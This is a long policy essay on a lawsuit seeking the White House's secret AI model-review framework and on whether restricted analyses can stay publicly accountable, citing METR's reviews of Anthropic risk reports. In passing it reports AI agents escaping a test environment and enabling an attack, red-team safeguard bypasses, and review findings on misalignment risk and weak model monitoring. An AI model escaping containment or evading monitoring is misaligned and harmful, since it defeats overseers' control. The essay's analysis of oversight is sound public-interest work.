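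On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records, including text messages and material held by MITRE, the nonprofit contractor running the project. The Pentagon had already promised to keep them, but she saw this as asking for trust without verification, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*. She had not yet decided whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies to the panel. A temporary panel can finish its work before a court rules on its duties, and if it has kept no records by then, winning the case would reveal little.

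### The suit for the White House's rules

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the text or terms of two programmes, the companies involved and the legal authority for each. The first was the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the White House had just finished. The second was GOLD EAGLE, which the government had announced in July as a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) describes GOLD EAGLE as a standing, voluntary structure for coordinating with the AI industry.

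The cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The law allows ten days to answer a request for faster processing, and the Treasury and the export-control bureau did not answer in that time. Protect Democracy sued all four offices on 1 September.

In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy said it was seeking only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" around classified benchmarks and thresholds, not the benchmarks or thresholds themselves. This concession was sensible because it gave up the material the government had the strongest grounds to keep secret and made it harder for the government to argue that the whole request was dangerous.

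FOIA gives priority to requesters whose main activity is informing the public, if the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. Protect Democracy gave several reasons for urgency, including that legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections, so Congress was about to decide the programme's future without having seen its terms.

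The group also argued that developers released new frontier models every few weeks or months, so information about the review could be out of date before an ordinary FOIA case ended. It pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but developers designing new safeguards could not tell whether the government's review tested for the same failure.

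The deadline in Congress was probably the best argument. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites cases in which judges set dates for releasing records, so that records on warrantless wiretapping could inform congressional hearings and records on the census would come out before the count ended. The argument about the pace of AI is harder for a court to accept, because it involves no particular deadline and would make almost every request about frontier models urgent. But the problem it describes is real, since a rule could govern several generations of models before a court decided whether the public could read it.

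Protect Democracy asked the court to make the government either release the records or justify withholding them by 30 September. Even if the court had granted this request in full, the government could still have withheld the records, because an agency ordered to respond faster can still claim any exemption.

On 15 September the two sides told the court that they had narrowed the request to four categories:

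- the text of the framework
- the GOLD EAGLE terms that the government had given to AI companies
- the documents identifying trusted partners
- the records identifying the legal authority for both programmes

Protect Democracy therefore dropped its broader request for the names of every company taking part or under consideration. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials later withheld key documents "despite" this agreement. The reported terms only settled what officials had to look for, so "despite" may wrongly suggest a broken promise. Protect Democracy did get an answer relatively quickly. By comparison, a researcher asked the Justice Department for its legal analysis of a US digital currency in November 2022 and was not refused until 2025, as he recounts in the Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ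 Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026).

### What the government withheld

The government's answer of 30 October came with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives the legal ground. It is named after Robert Vaughn, a law professor who sued for government personnel reports in the early 1970s. Because he could not argue effectively about documents only the government had read, a federal appeals court required agencies to itemise and justify what they withheld.

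Protect Democracy posted the letter and index on its website. The table follows the summary in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy required by another law), 5 (internal advice) |
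| Draft of the executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The index lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the government had agreed to look for them. Written terms may not have existed, or another department may have had them.

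The draft order is the easiest record to justify withholding, because it predates the president's decision and includes discussion between the cyber office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The final order is already public.

It is odder that the government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. The four offices may have had no finished document on that question, since a purely voluntary programme might not need one. A legal opinion could also exist at the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy did not sue.

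A separate request to the Justice Department might not help much. In November the department refused to release a memo justifying President Trump's acceptance of a jet from Qatar, partly citing presidential privilege, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege to avoid turning over Qatari Air Force* (2026). A White House official called this standard procedure. The department had also withheld the digital currency analysis, as internal deliberation and legal advice, and the suit over it was dismissed that month.

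The claim that the messages about trusted partners contain business information is plausible, since the government said the names came from confidential customer lists. But names are easy to mask, and the rest of a message might show what conditions an organisation had to accept, or which official approved it, without identifying any customer.

The government's Exemption 3 claim looks weaker. It relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose approaching expiry Protect Democracy had given as a reason to hurry. The Act requires agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures that companies share under it, such as descriptions of malicious code. A customer list does not obviously fit either category, and a framework written by officials fits even less. The government may explain the connection in more detail later in the case.

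Exemption 5 also fits the framework poorly. The privilege for internal deliberation usually does not protect a rule that officials have adopted, and an official had confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete. The government also invoked the privilege for presidential communications, which is stronger because it can cover a whole document, including one written after a decision. But in 2013 a federal judge refused to apply that privilege to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, because the White House had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. She warned against "secret law". The White House went through its AI framework with companies outside government, which should make the privilege harder to claim.

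### Unclassified in August, secret in October

The use of Exemption 1 is the most puzzling part of the reply, because the exemption covers only classified information and a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Several explanations could reconcile the reply with what the official implied.

One possibility is that the official never meant to describe the framework's status. The remark that Axios reported was about unclassified "things" in general and did not name the framework. Protect Democracy treated it as an admission that the framework was unclassified. That is the natural reading, since the reporters had asked about the framework, but the official could also have been speaking generally without having checked.

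Officials may instead have classified the document later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request. Both statements would then have been true when the government made them. But this would raise the question of what had become more dangerous since August, when White House staff went through the text with companies.

The best explanation is that only part of the framework is classified. The executive order requires a classified threshold for deciding which models the government reviews, and the framework might quote or describe it. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House argued that some aspects of the evaluation had to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. An official could then loosely call the framework unclassified while a lawyer correctly claimed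 Exemption 1 for one paragraph. The government would still need a good reason to withhold the other paragraphs.

The government may also have claimed too much. It told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that does not match the standard for any of the three classification levels. The wording could be careless, or it could mean that nobody had settled on a level, and a judge would probably want to know which.

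The index describes 27 of the 28 messages to AI companies as emails. Ordinary email is not an approved way to send classified information, so either the government used a secure system and wrote to people with clearances, or it classified the messages after sending them.

### How a judge would decide

No ruling on the withheld records had been reported by early December. If the case continues, the government will have to prove that each exemption applies, normally through an official's sworn statement describing the harm that release would cause. On national security, judges in Washington usually accept such a statement if it is reasonably specific and plausible, unless other evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. They defer because officials know more about foreign threats, and because a fact that looks harmless alone may be useful to a foreign intelligence service that already has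 related facts.

This deference can protect even mundane documents. In 2012 a judge ordered the US Trade Representative to release a classified paper on how American negotiators had interpreted the phrase "in like circumstances" in abandoned trade talks. An appeals court reversed the order the next year because it found the agency's prediction of harm to future negotiations plausible. A court would probably find it at least as plausible that foreign spies could exploit the rules for handling unreleased AI models.

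The August remark gives Protect Democracy limited help. Courts let a requester defeat Exemption 1 if the government has officially published the same information. An anonymous comment about a document's status does not disclose its contents, and leaks from the companies' briefing are not official publication. The remark is more useful as evidence that nobody had classified the framework when the official spoke. The government could rebut that evidence with a dated classification record, if it has one.

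A judge can also read the disputed documents in private. Congress made this power explicit in 1974, overriding President Ford's veto, after the Supreme Court had held that judges could not inspect classified records to separate the secret parts from the rest. Judges often decline to read the documents when the official's statement is detailed enough. They are more willing when the document is short, and seven pages would take only a few minutes to read.

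A judge's private inspection is not as good as an open argument. Protect Democracy's lawyers could not see the text, so they could not point out that a supposedly sensitive rule was common practice in the industry. But a judge could notice without much technical knowledge that a paragraph only told companies where to send an application.

Protect Democracy's best hope may therefore be the agency's duty to release whatever can be separated from the exempt passages. The judge must decide whether the agency has met that duty. The government said it could not release any part of the 60 pages, which is hard to believe of the framework unless the presidential privilege covers all of it. Axios reported that the framework was supposed to set out requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Some of the security measures might help a spy, but the ordinary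 confidentiality terms probably would not.

Courts have ordered the partial release of sensitive legal documents before. In 2014 an appeals court in New York released the legal analysis in a secret Justice Department memo but kept intelligence details redacted. The memo concerned the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, in a drone strike in Yemen. Officials had publicly defended the strike's legality and released a paper containing much of the same reasoning. The White House has published far less about its AI framework, so Protect Democracy's case is weaker on that point.

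### What each suit could win

EPIC's lawsuit was about what kind of body the commission was. Once McFadden decided that, the commission had to process requests for all its records and open its future meetings, even though he had not ruled on the contents of any document. It could still redact individual passages.

Protect Democracy cannot win that kind of victory. The cyber office already accepts that FOIA applies to it, and proposed its own FOIA regulations in March 2026. The dispute concerns 60 particular pages. If Protect Democracy won the release of all of them, the public could read the July version of the framework and the names of the trusted partners up to mid-September. Protect Democracy would have to make a new request to see a later revision, and the government could claim the same exemptions again. It also could not use FOIA to make officials hold their next industry briefing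 in public.

The index nevertheless shows that the earliest message approving trusted partners is dated 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework, so the government was deciding who could have early access before it had finished the rules. The latest is dated 17 September, which suggests that the government was still making such decisions while it argued in court over whether anyone else could read the messages.

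## What do critics say secrecy costs, and how do its defenders reply?

Protect Democracy's lawsuit may settle whether the law lets the White House withhold its AI review rules, but not whether withholding them was wise. Critics of government secrecy say that citizens cannot consent to or oppose a policy they cannot see, and that mistakes in a restricted analysis last longer. They also say that officials cite security to hide other motives, and that selective disclosure favours insiders. Most of these arguments grew out of wars and intelligence work, so they apply to some withheld AI documents much better than to others.

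### Policies that citizens cannot see

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) that voters cannot hold officials to account without knowing what they do, but some policies that voters would support only work in secret. A government that plans to devalue its currency, for instance, cannot announce the date. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, quotes Thompson's solution to this dilemma as "second order publicity about first order secrecy". On this view, a government may keep a secret if people can debate the decision to keep it.

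Thompson and Amy Gutmann had earlier turned a similar idea into a test, which the political theorist Rahul Sagar examines in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Under this test, the government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens must be able to judge the policy beforehand and the details afterwards. A government that wanted secret prisons, for example, would need public approval for having them, but could keep quiet about any particular prison.

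Executive Order 14409 passes part of this test, because anyone can read in it that the threshold for reviewing AI models will be classified, and can object. The withheld framework is harder to judge, because the test doesn't define where a policy ends and its details begin. Critics would call the seven-page framework the policy itself, while officials could answer that the order is the policy and the framework contains the details. A sensible definition of the policy would include whatever people need to know to argue for or against it. For a review of AI models, that probably covers who decides and on what grounds.

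Sagar doubts that such a test can restrain a government that doesn't want to be restrained. Explaining why something must stay secret can give part of it away, so the government also has to judge how much explanation is safe. A reluctant government will offer only very general reasons. His example was the US intelligence budget. Successive administrations had refused to publish the total, and William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had warned that publishing a single figure would start a debate that soon led to details of the agencies' work.

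In 2007, Congress required the government to publish the total. Officials have released it every year since, without having to publish the breakdown. Colby's prediction was apparently sincere, but it was too pessimistic. The case suggests that officials can overestimate the harm of a modest disclosure for decades, and that a legislature can sometimes correct them.

It also matters whether outsiders know that a secret exists. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow if the public knows officials are withholding something, and deep if a small group of similar officials hides even its existence. Most secrets fall in between, and their depth depends on how many and what sorts of people know, how much they know, and how soon they learn it.

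Pozen thinks shallow secrets are often defensible and deep ones rarely are. Outsiders know that a shallow secret exists, so they can ask for it, sue for it or offer information that might change the decision. They can't do any of this with a deep secret because they don't know it exists. Deep secrets may also be more prone to dramatic leaks, because an official who objects has few people to complain to. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, exposed the Bush administration's secret surveillance programme by telephoning *The New York Times*.

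Pozen acknowledges that a deep secret can do some good. Health officials who discover a new virus might prevent a panic by saying nothing until they know how dangerous it is. But they would be deciding alone that avoiding panic matters more than letting people take precautions, and medical training doesn't qualify them to make that choice for everyone.

By this measure the White House framework is a shallow secret. The public learned from the order that the framework was coming and from an official that it was finished, so critics could write letters and go to court. The report on NIST's 2024 exercise was a deeper secret. The exercise took place at a conference, but most outsiders had no reason to know that a finished report existed until WIRED described it in 2025. But the law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points out that governments also use shallow secrets to conceal illegal acts.

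Defenders of secrecy reply that voters elect people to handle such matters for them. In a second article, *Why states have no right to privacy*, Mokrosinska (2018) gives this reply a philosophical basis. Citizens of a democracy generally accept that the government's decisions bind them even when they disagree. She argues that the authority to make binding decisions includes a right to keep some things secret. She doesn't think governments have a right to privacy, because that right covers matters that are nobody else's business, and a government's conduct concerns its citizens.

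Legislators and judges can inspect the secrets on the public's behalf, but Sagar sees two weaknesses in this arrangement. First, the executive controls the information, so it can decide how much the overseers see. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, for example, learned about warrantless wiretapping from the press. Second, overseers who find a problem are not allowed to announce it, so citizens cannot tell good oversight from bad.

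The defenders' reply is stronger when someone outside the executive has read the document. The groups that wrote to the White House in September were still asking it to tell Congress what the AI framework's rules said. In June, the Brennan Center had described Congress as "missing in action" on AI testing, although only Congress can create and fund an independent body to do that testing.

### Mistakes in a closed analysis

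Secrecy can also make a government worse informed. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator who led a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, concluded from Cold War history that secrecy had stopped American officials from assessing the Soviet Union accurately. Pozen, who cites him, explains that this can happen even if everyone involved is honest, because fewer people can point out a missing fact and members of a small group tend to reinforce one another's biases.

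The best-known recent example is the American intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons. The full, classified document ran to about 90 pages. Three days after finishing it, the intelligence agencies published a much shorter white paper, and Congress voted to authorise war the following week.

The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two versions in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence. The classified estimate introduced many conclusions with phrases such as "we judge" or "we assess". The white paper dropped many of these phrases and so presented opinions as facts. Both documents guessed at the size of Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, but the white paper left out the estimate's caveat that the agencies had little specific information about those weapons.

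The agencies had also disagreed about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most thought the tubes were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were probably for ordinary rockets. The white paper mentioned that some specialists disagreed but didn't name their agencies, so readers couldn't tell that the people who knew most about centrifuges were among the doubters.

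The white paper read like a complete document, so the public didn't know that caveats were missing. Harris and Harris, by contrast, marked the gaps in their report on data centres with asterisks. In Pozen's terms, the estimate was a shallow secret and the missing caveats were a deeper one.

Members of Congress could read the full estimate in guarded rooms on Capitol Hill, without their staff. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. That figure is approximate because it came from congressional aides who looked after the document. Senators could also attend briefings. Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, read the full estimate and voted against the war. Because the dissents were classified, he could not freely explain to voters what the white paper had left out.

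Defenders of secrecy reply that specialists can check an analysis without its being published, and the Iraq case partly supports them. The Energy Department's specialists were right about the tubes, and they gave their view inside the closed process. A later episode supports the defenders more strongly. Soon after the estimate, the United States obtained documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It gave them to the International Atomic Energy Agency in February 2003, and a month later the agency announced that they were not authentic. The United States chose the agency as a reader, but the agency reached its conclusions independently of the American government.

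Still, the closed process as a whole failed. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Publishing the full estimate would have shown Congress and the public, before they had to decide, how weak the evidence was. It might not have prevented the agencies' errors, since outsiders could not visit Iraqi factories and several foreign intelligence services made similar mistakes.

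Some evidence also suggests that closed meetings help people think. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, cites studies of the Swiss parliament and the EU's Council of Ministers suggesting that opening meetings to the public makes deadlock more likely and lowers the quality of debate. In Global Brief's *Secrecy and Good Governance*, former US official Daniel Fata says he relied on secrecy to debate national security issues and make recommendations.

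These findings support keeping discussions private more than keeping conclusions private. A closed meeting may help officials argue frankly, but it can't supply a fact that nobody in the room knows. Pozen adds that frankness requires secrecy only about what people said. Everyone knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, and this knowledge does not seem to harm the discussions. In *Secret Government*, Brian Kogelmann argues that legislators should debate in private, and he would combine private debate with outside accountability and a careful choice of participants.

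A secret forecast about AI could easily repeat the Iraq mistake. Suppose officials conclude that a rival country is a year away from a decisive advantage. They would have little direct evidence, the stakes would be enormous, and a summary for ministers would probably leave out some of the doubts. If the forecast were published, outside specialists in AI could test it against published research, whereas most people could not check claims about Iraqi factories this way.

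Test results benefit from outside scrutiny too. CAISI and DeepSeek both published their figures for V4 Pro, so readers could see that much of their disagreement came from the choice of tests. Jake Taylor, a former White House science official who set up CAISI, argued in August 2026 that the benefits of trusted, independent testing standards outweigh any risk of disclosure to adversaries. That seems right for most scores, but it is much less convincing for a working method of attack, because publishing it would equip attackers and a cleared specialist can look for errors without publication.

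### Security as a cover for other motives

Overclassification means classifying information that doesn't need to be classified, or classifying it at too high a level. At a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, then the Pentagon official responsible for counterintelligence and security, estimated that about half of classified information was overclassified. William Leonard, who ran the Information Security Oversight Office, told the same hearing that the share was probably higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Rodney McDaniel, a senior official on President Reagan's National Security Council, thought that only about a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets.

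These figures are impressions, since none of the four had independent reviewers check a random sample of documents. They had all read a great deal of classified material, though, and Haave and Leonard were admitting faults in a system they helped to run. Kean's figure may be high for current documents, because he was reading about an attack that had already happened.

The government's final appeals panel provides firmer evidence, because its members read the disputed documents. According to the oversight office's figures, the panel has released most of the documents it has decided on, at least in part. But these are cases that someone thought worth appealing, and many of the documents were decades old. The number of secrets is weaker evidence. Agencies reported more than 23 million classification actions in 2008, according to Pozen, but Sagar points out that a large number doesn't show that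 any particular secret was unnecessary.

Much overclassification is probably just caution, since officials may lose their jobs for revealing a secret but rarely suffer for classifying too much. Some of it has less innocent motives. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that the main concern of people who classify documents is government embarrassment, not national security.

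Exceptions also tend to grow. British law lets ministers veto a disclosure, and the government's policy was to do so only in exceptional cases. Ministers vetoed the release of minutes from Cabinet meetings about invading Iraq. According to Mokrosinska's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the Information Commissioner replied that the most significant meetings would always count as exceptional. Mokrosinska thinks this is a general problem with appeals to necessity. Once a government may break a rule in an emergency, it can argue that each new threat justifies breaking it a little sooner.

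In AI, the clearest suspected example is NIST's report on the 139 bypasses, which WIRED's sources said officials held back for political reasons. A participant in a red-teaming exercise (in which people attack a system to find its faults) confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that their report never came out. The participant noted that this was in January 2025, the month Trump took office, and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

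The sources give different reasons why the report might have offended anyone. According to The Decoder, one participant blamed political hostility to work on diversity and inclusion, while another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025 the new administration's AI plan called for this kind of testing, so officials are less likely to have objected to the method, though they may have objected to some of the topics.

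Besides attack methods, the report contained participants' criticism of NIST's official guide to the risks of generative AI. They had used the guide and found some of its categories too vague to be useful. That criticism would not have helped an attacker, and companies that relied on the guide needed to know about it. Whatever the motive, withholding the whole report protected the guide from criticism as well as AI systems from misuse.

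Defenders usually reply that abuse of secrecy calls for better rules, and that general disclosure would be an overreaction. Even if half of all classified information is harmless, releasing everything would also expose the other half, which may not be. Three American lawyers proposed a rule to limit such abuse in a 2010 article on presidential secrecy, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes. Officials would have to justify secrecy on the grounds that disclosure would significantly harm the nation, and never on the grounds that it would harm their own political prospects.

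This reply is right about the aim, but someone has to apply the rule. Executive Order 13526 already forbids officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment, yet officials themselves usually judge whether they have complied, which Sagar compares to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". The ban also doesn't apply when an agency leaves an unclassified report unpublished.

### Insiders and everyone else

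Moynihan saw secrecy as a form of regulation that insiders use to raise their own status and influence. When officials show a document only to chosen companies, those companies gain a more concrete advantage. A developer that knows how the government will review its next model can plan the release date, reassure customers and prepare its paperwork, while a competitor without that knowledge has to guess.

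Justin Hendrix, the editor of the nonprofit news site Tech Policy Press, wrote a statement supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) says that the site had covered classified programmes but had never seen a few private parties receive special access to the details of an unclassified, public regulatory system. Reporters couldn't tell readers which companies were taking part or how the government had chosen them. After the export-control order against Anthropic in June, for example, the government at first restored access to one model for only about 100 organisations, which it named in an unpublished annex.

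Hendrix worried that journalists could not find out whether corruption had occurred, but he did not claim that it had. The Brennan Center noted that some AI developers had made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. That doesn't show that a donation bought anyone a favourable review. The secrecy also harms honest participants, because a company that won its place on merit can't prove it.

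Defenders reply that the invited firms are the ones whose cooperation the government needs. The review is voluntary and only a handful of companies build models that are likely to qualify, so it makes sense for officials to ask those companies first whether a draft is workable. A frank conversation may also be easier in private. John Ferejohn, in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, accepts that experts sometimes have to work out an effective policy in closed sessions, but warns that such sessions can harm people outside the room.

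Openness also favors some groups over others. The American Interest's *The Transparency Paradox* (2015) points out that businesses use public records to learn what their rivals are doing, and that people who lose a legislative fight use them to reopen it during implementation. A large AI company with a team of lawyers could exploit a published framework better than a startup could.

But the startup would at least have the text. The need for cooperation justifies talking to certain firms early, but it doesn't explain why the other firms still cannot read the result once officials have finished it.

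The charge of favouritism is weaker when the document describes a fault that its readers can repair. If the government warns only the operators of certain data centres about an attack, it favours them over everyone else, but for a reason anyone can understand. The favouritism becomes suspect if the government warns one operator but not another with the same equipment.

### Hidden details and hidden rules

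The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it has to be kept secret. His test applies to the principle, so a particular action may still be secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia. The police cannot announce the date, because the criminals would hide. This doesn't make the operation unjust, because the police can still publish the principle that they may raid without warning.

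Citizens can debate whether the government should pay for repairs or make operators carry them out without knowing how to disable a data centre, just as they don't need to know the date of the raid. The objections about consent and insiders therefore have little force here. The objection about uncorrected mistakes is stronger, since outsiders cannot check whether the $20,000 attack in the Gladstone report would work. Independent specialists could check it in private, and the author could explain the harm of publication precisely enough for the specialists to judge whether security was the real reason for withholding the method.

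People who cannot read the rules of a government review cannot say whether they are too strict, too weak or unfair to smaller companies. The people best placed to notice a practical mistake, such as a deadline that a small developer can't meet, may not have been invited to read them. All four objections are strong when applied to rules.

Publishing rules also has relatively few drawbacks. In *The Transparency Tax*, Andrew Keane Woods (2018) argues that transparency has real drawbacks, but finds that governments can be fully open about what the law requires of people. The AI framework affects when a company can release a model and who gets to use it first, so outsiders have an interest in its contents, even though officials could object that it is voluntary and so requires nothing.

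Some rules do fail if everyone knows them. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that certain exceptions to a moral rule are harmless only while few people know about them. If officials quietly overlooked models that barely exceeded the review threshold, publicizing this would encourage developers to build models just above it. This reasoning could justify withholding a sentence or a number, but it would be hard to justify withholding seven pages on the same grounds.

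The threshold is the hardest case because it is both a technical detail and a rule. A developer could exploit it, as defenders of secrecy fear, but it also determines whose models the government examines. In an article that Hendrix cites, Merve Hickok pointed out that even a model's own developers might not learn how it scored if they lacked security clearances. The company could not then contest a mistaken result, and officials might never learn of the mistake.

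## Can an analysis stay restricted and still be answerable to the public?

A restricted analysis can still be answerable to the public if someone independent of its author reads all of it and can tell everyone else whether it is sound. AI companies, legislatures and governments have tried several such arrangements, which differ mainly in who chooses the reader and how much the reader may say.

### Outside reviewers who report publicly

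METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A large speed-up could produce dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared for them.

METR saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to hand over information.

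In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

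METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted material, but METR said its descriptions covered all the ones that mattered to its conclusions. Readers of the Gladstone report, by contrast, can see from the asterisks that something is missing, but can't tell whether a conclusion depends on it.

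Even so, outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public would therefore have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Other specialists might have changed that view again, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. He also took METR to be implying that the hidden evidence made an even stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but readers who already expect rapid progress will naturally assume that the redacted parts support their view.

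Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The second reason is serious, and Bostrom had the same worry about sharing algorithms. But because McCandlish gave both reasons for the same redactions, outsiders can't tell how many redactions safety alone would justify.

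The arrangement was most useful where METR could compare a public document with the private version. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post. METR read a private version and other internal data. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

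In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The public already had METR's independent opinion to compare with this statement, though the timing doesn't prove that the review prompted it.

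In October, METR had reviewed another part of the same risk report, on whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

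Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. The public still hasn't seen the examples, but it knows that leaving them out made the company look better. That information is useful because an omission deserves more suspicion when it makes its author look better.

Some redactions don't affect a report's conclusions. METR also withheld material from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, a METR employee, listed these online and said that none of them had affected the conclusions. A statement like this reveals almost nothing about the withheld material and keeps readers from imagining something worse.

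METR has not always judged whether a company had good reason to withhold something. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, it noted that the report relied substantially on private evidence. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR had not considered whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A reviewer who has read the whole text is well placed to judge this, and could give a verdict on the secrecy as well as the findings.

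The other weakness is that the company chooses its reviewer. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for these reviews, but AI companies supply the access and computing credits it uses. A company that disliked a review could invite someone else next time. METR contradicted Anthropic twice in three weeks, which is some evidence that these pressures haven't made it timid.

It would be safer if someone other than the company's managers could order a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose its directors, could have requested a review of the August report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

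Secrets could also leak through a reviewer. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, which are listed in its *Updates*. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. METR believed that attackers had not reached anything sensitive in either incident.

### Laws that set conditions for redaction

METR could describe Anthropic's redactions because the two organisations had agreed that it could. A law can impose such conditions on companies that would not accept them otherwise.

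California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

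In return, the developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An unexplained redaction would therefore break the law, but a developer could say very little and claim that anything more would reveal the secret.

The duty to keep the full text matters because the state's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation of the law. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an accident later showed that a developer had masked a warning to avoid embarrassment, the original would still exist, and the attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation. But the Act doesn't require developers to show an official the full text when they publish, so in most cases nobody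 outside the company will compare it with the published version.

Employees may be the better check in practice. SB 53 protects staff who work on assessing serious safety risks if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the authorities. A safety researcher who saw their own passage redacted for a false reason could tell the attorney general without first persuading a journalist. This works only if the researcher knows the official reason and is willing to risk their career by reporting the redaction.

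The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a stronger check. It would have required developers to send their redacted safety plans to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Those offices could also have requested the plans with only the redactions that federal law required. Officials could then have compared the two texts before anything went wrong.

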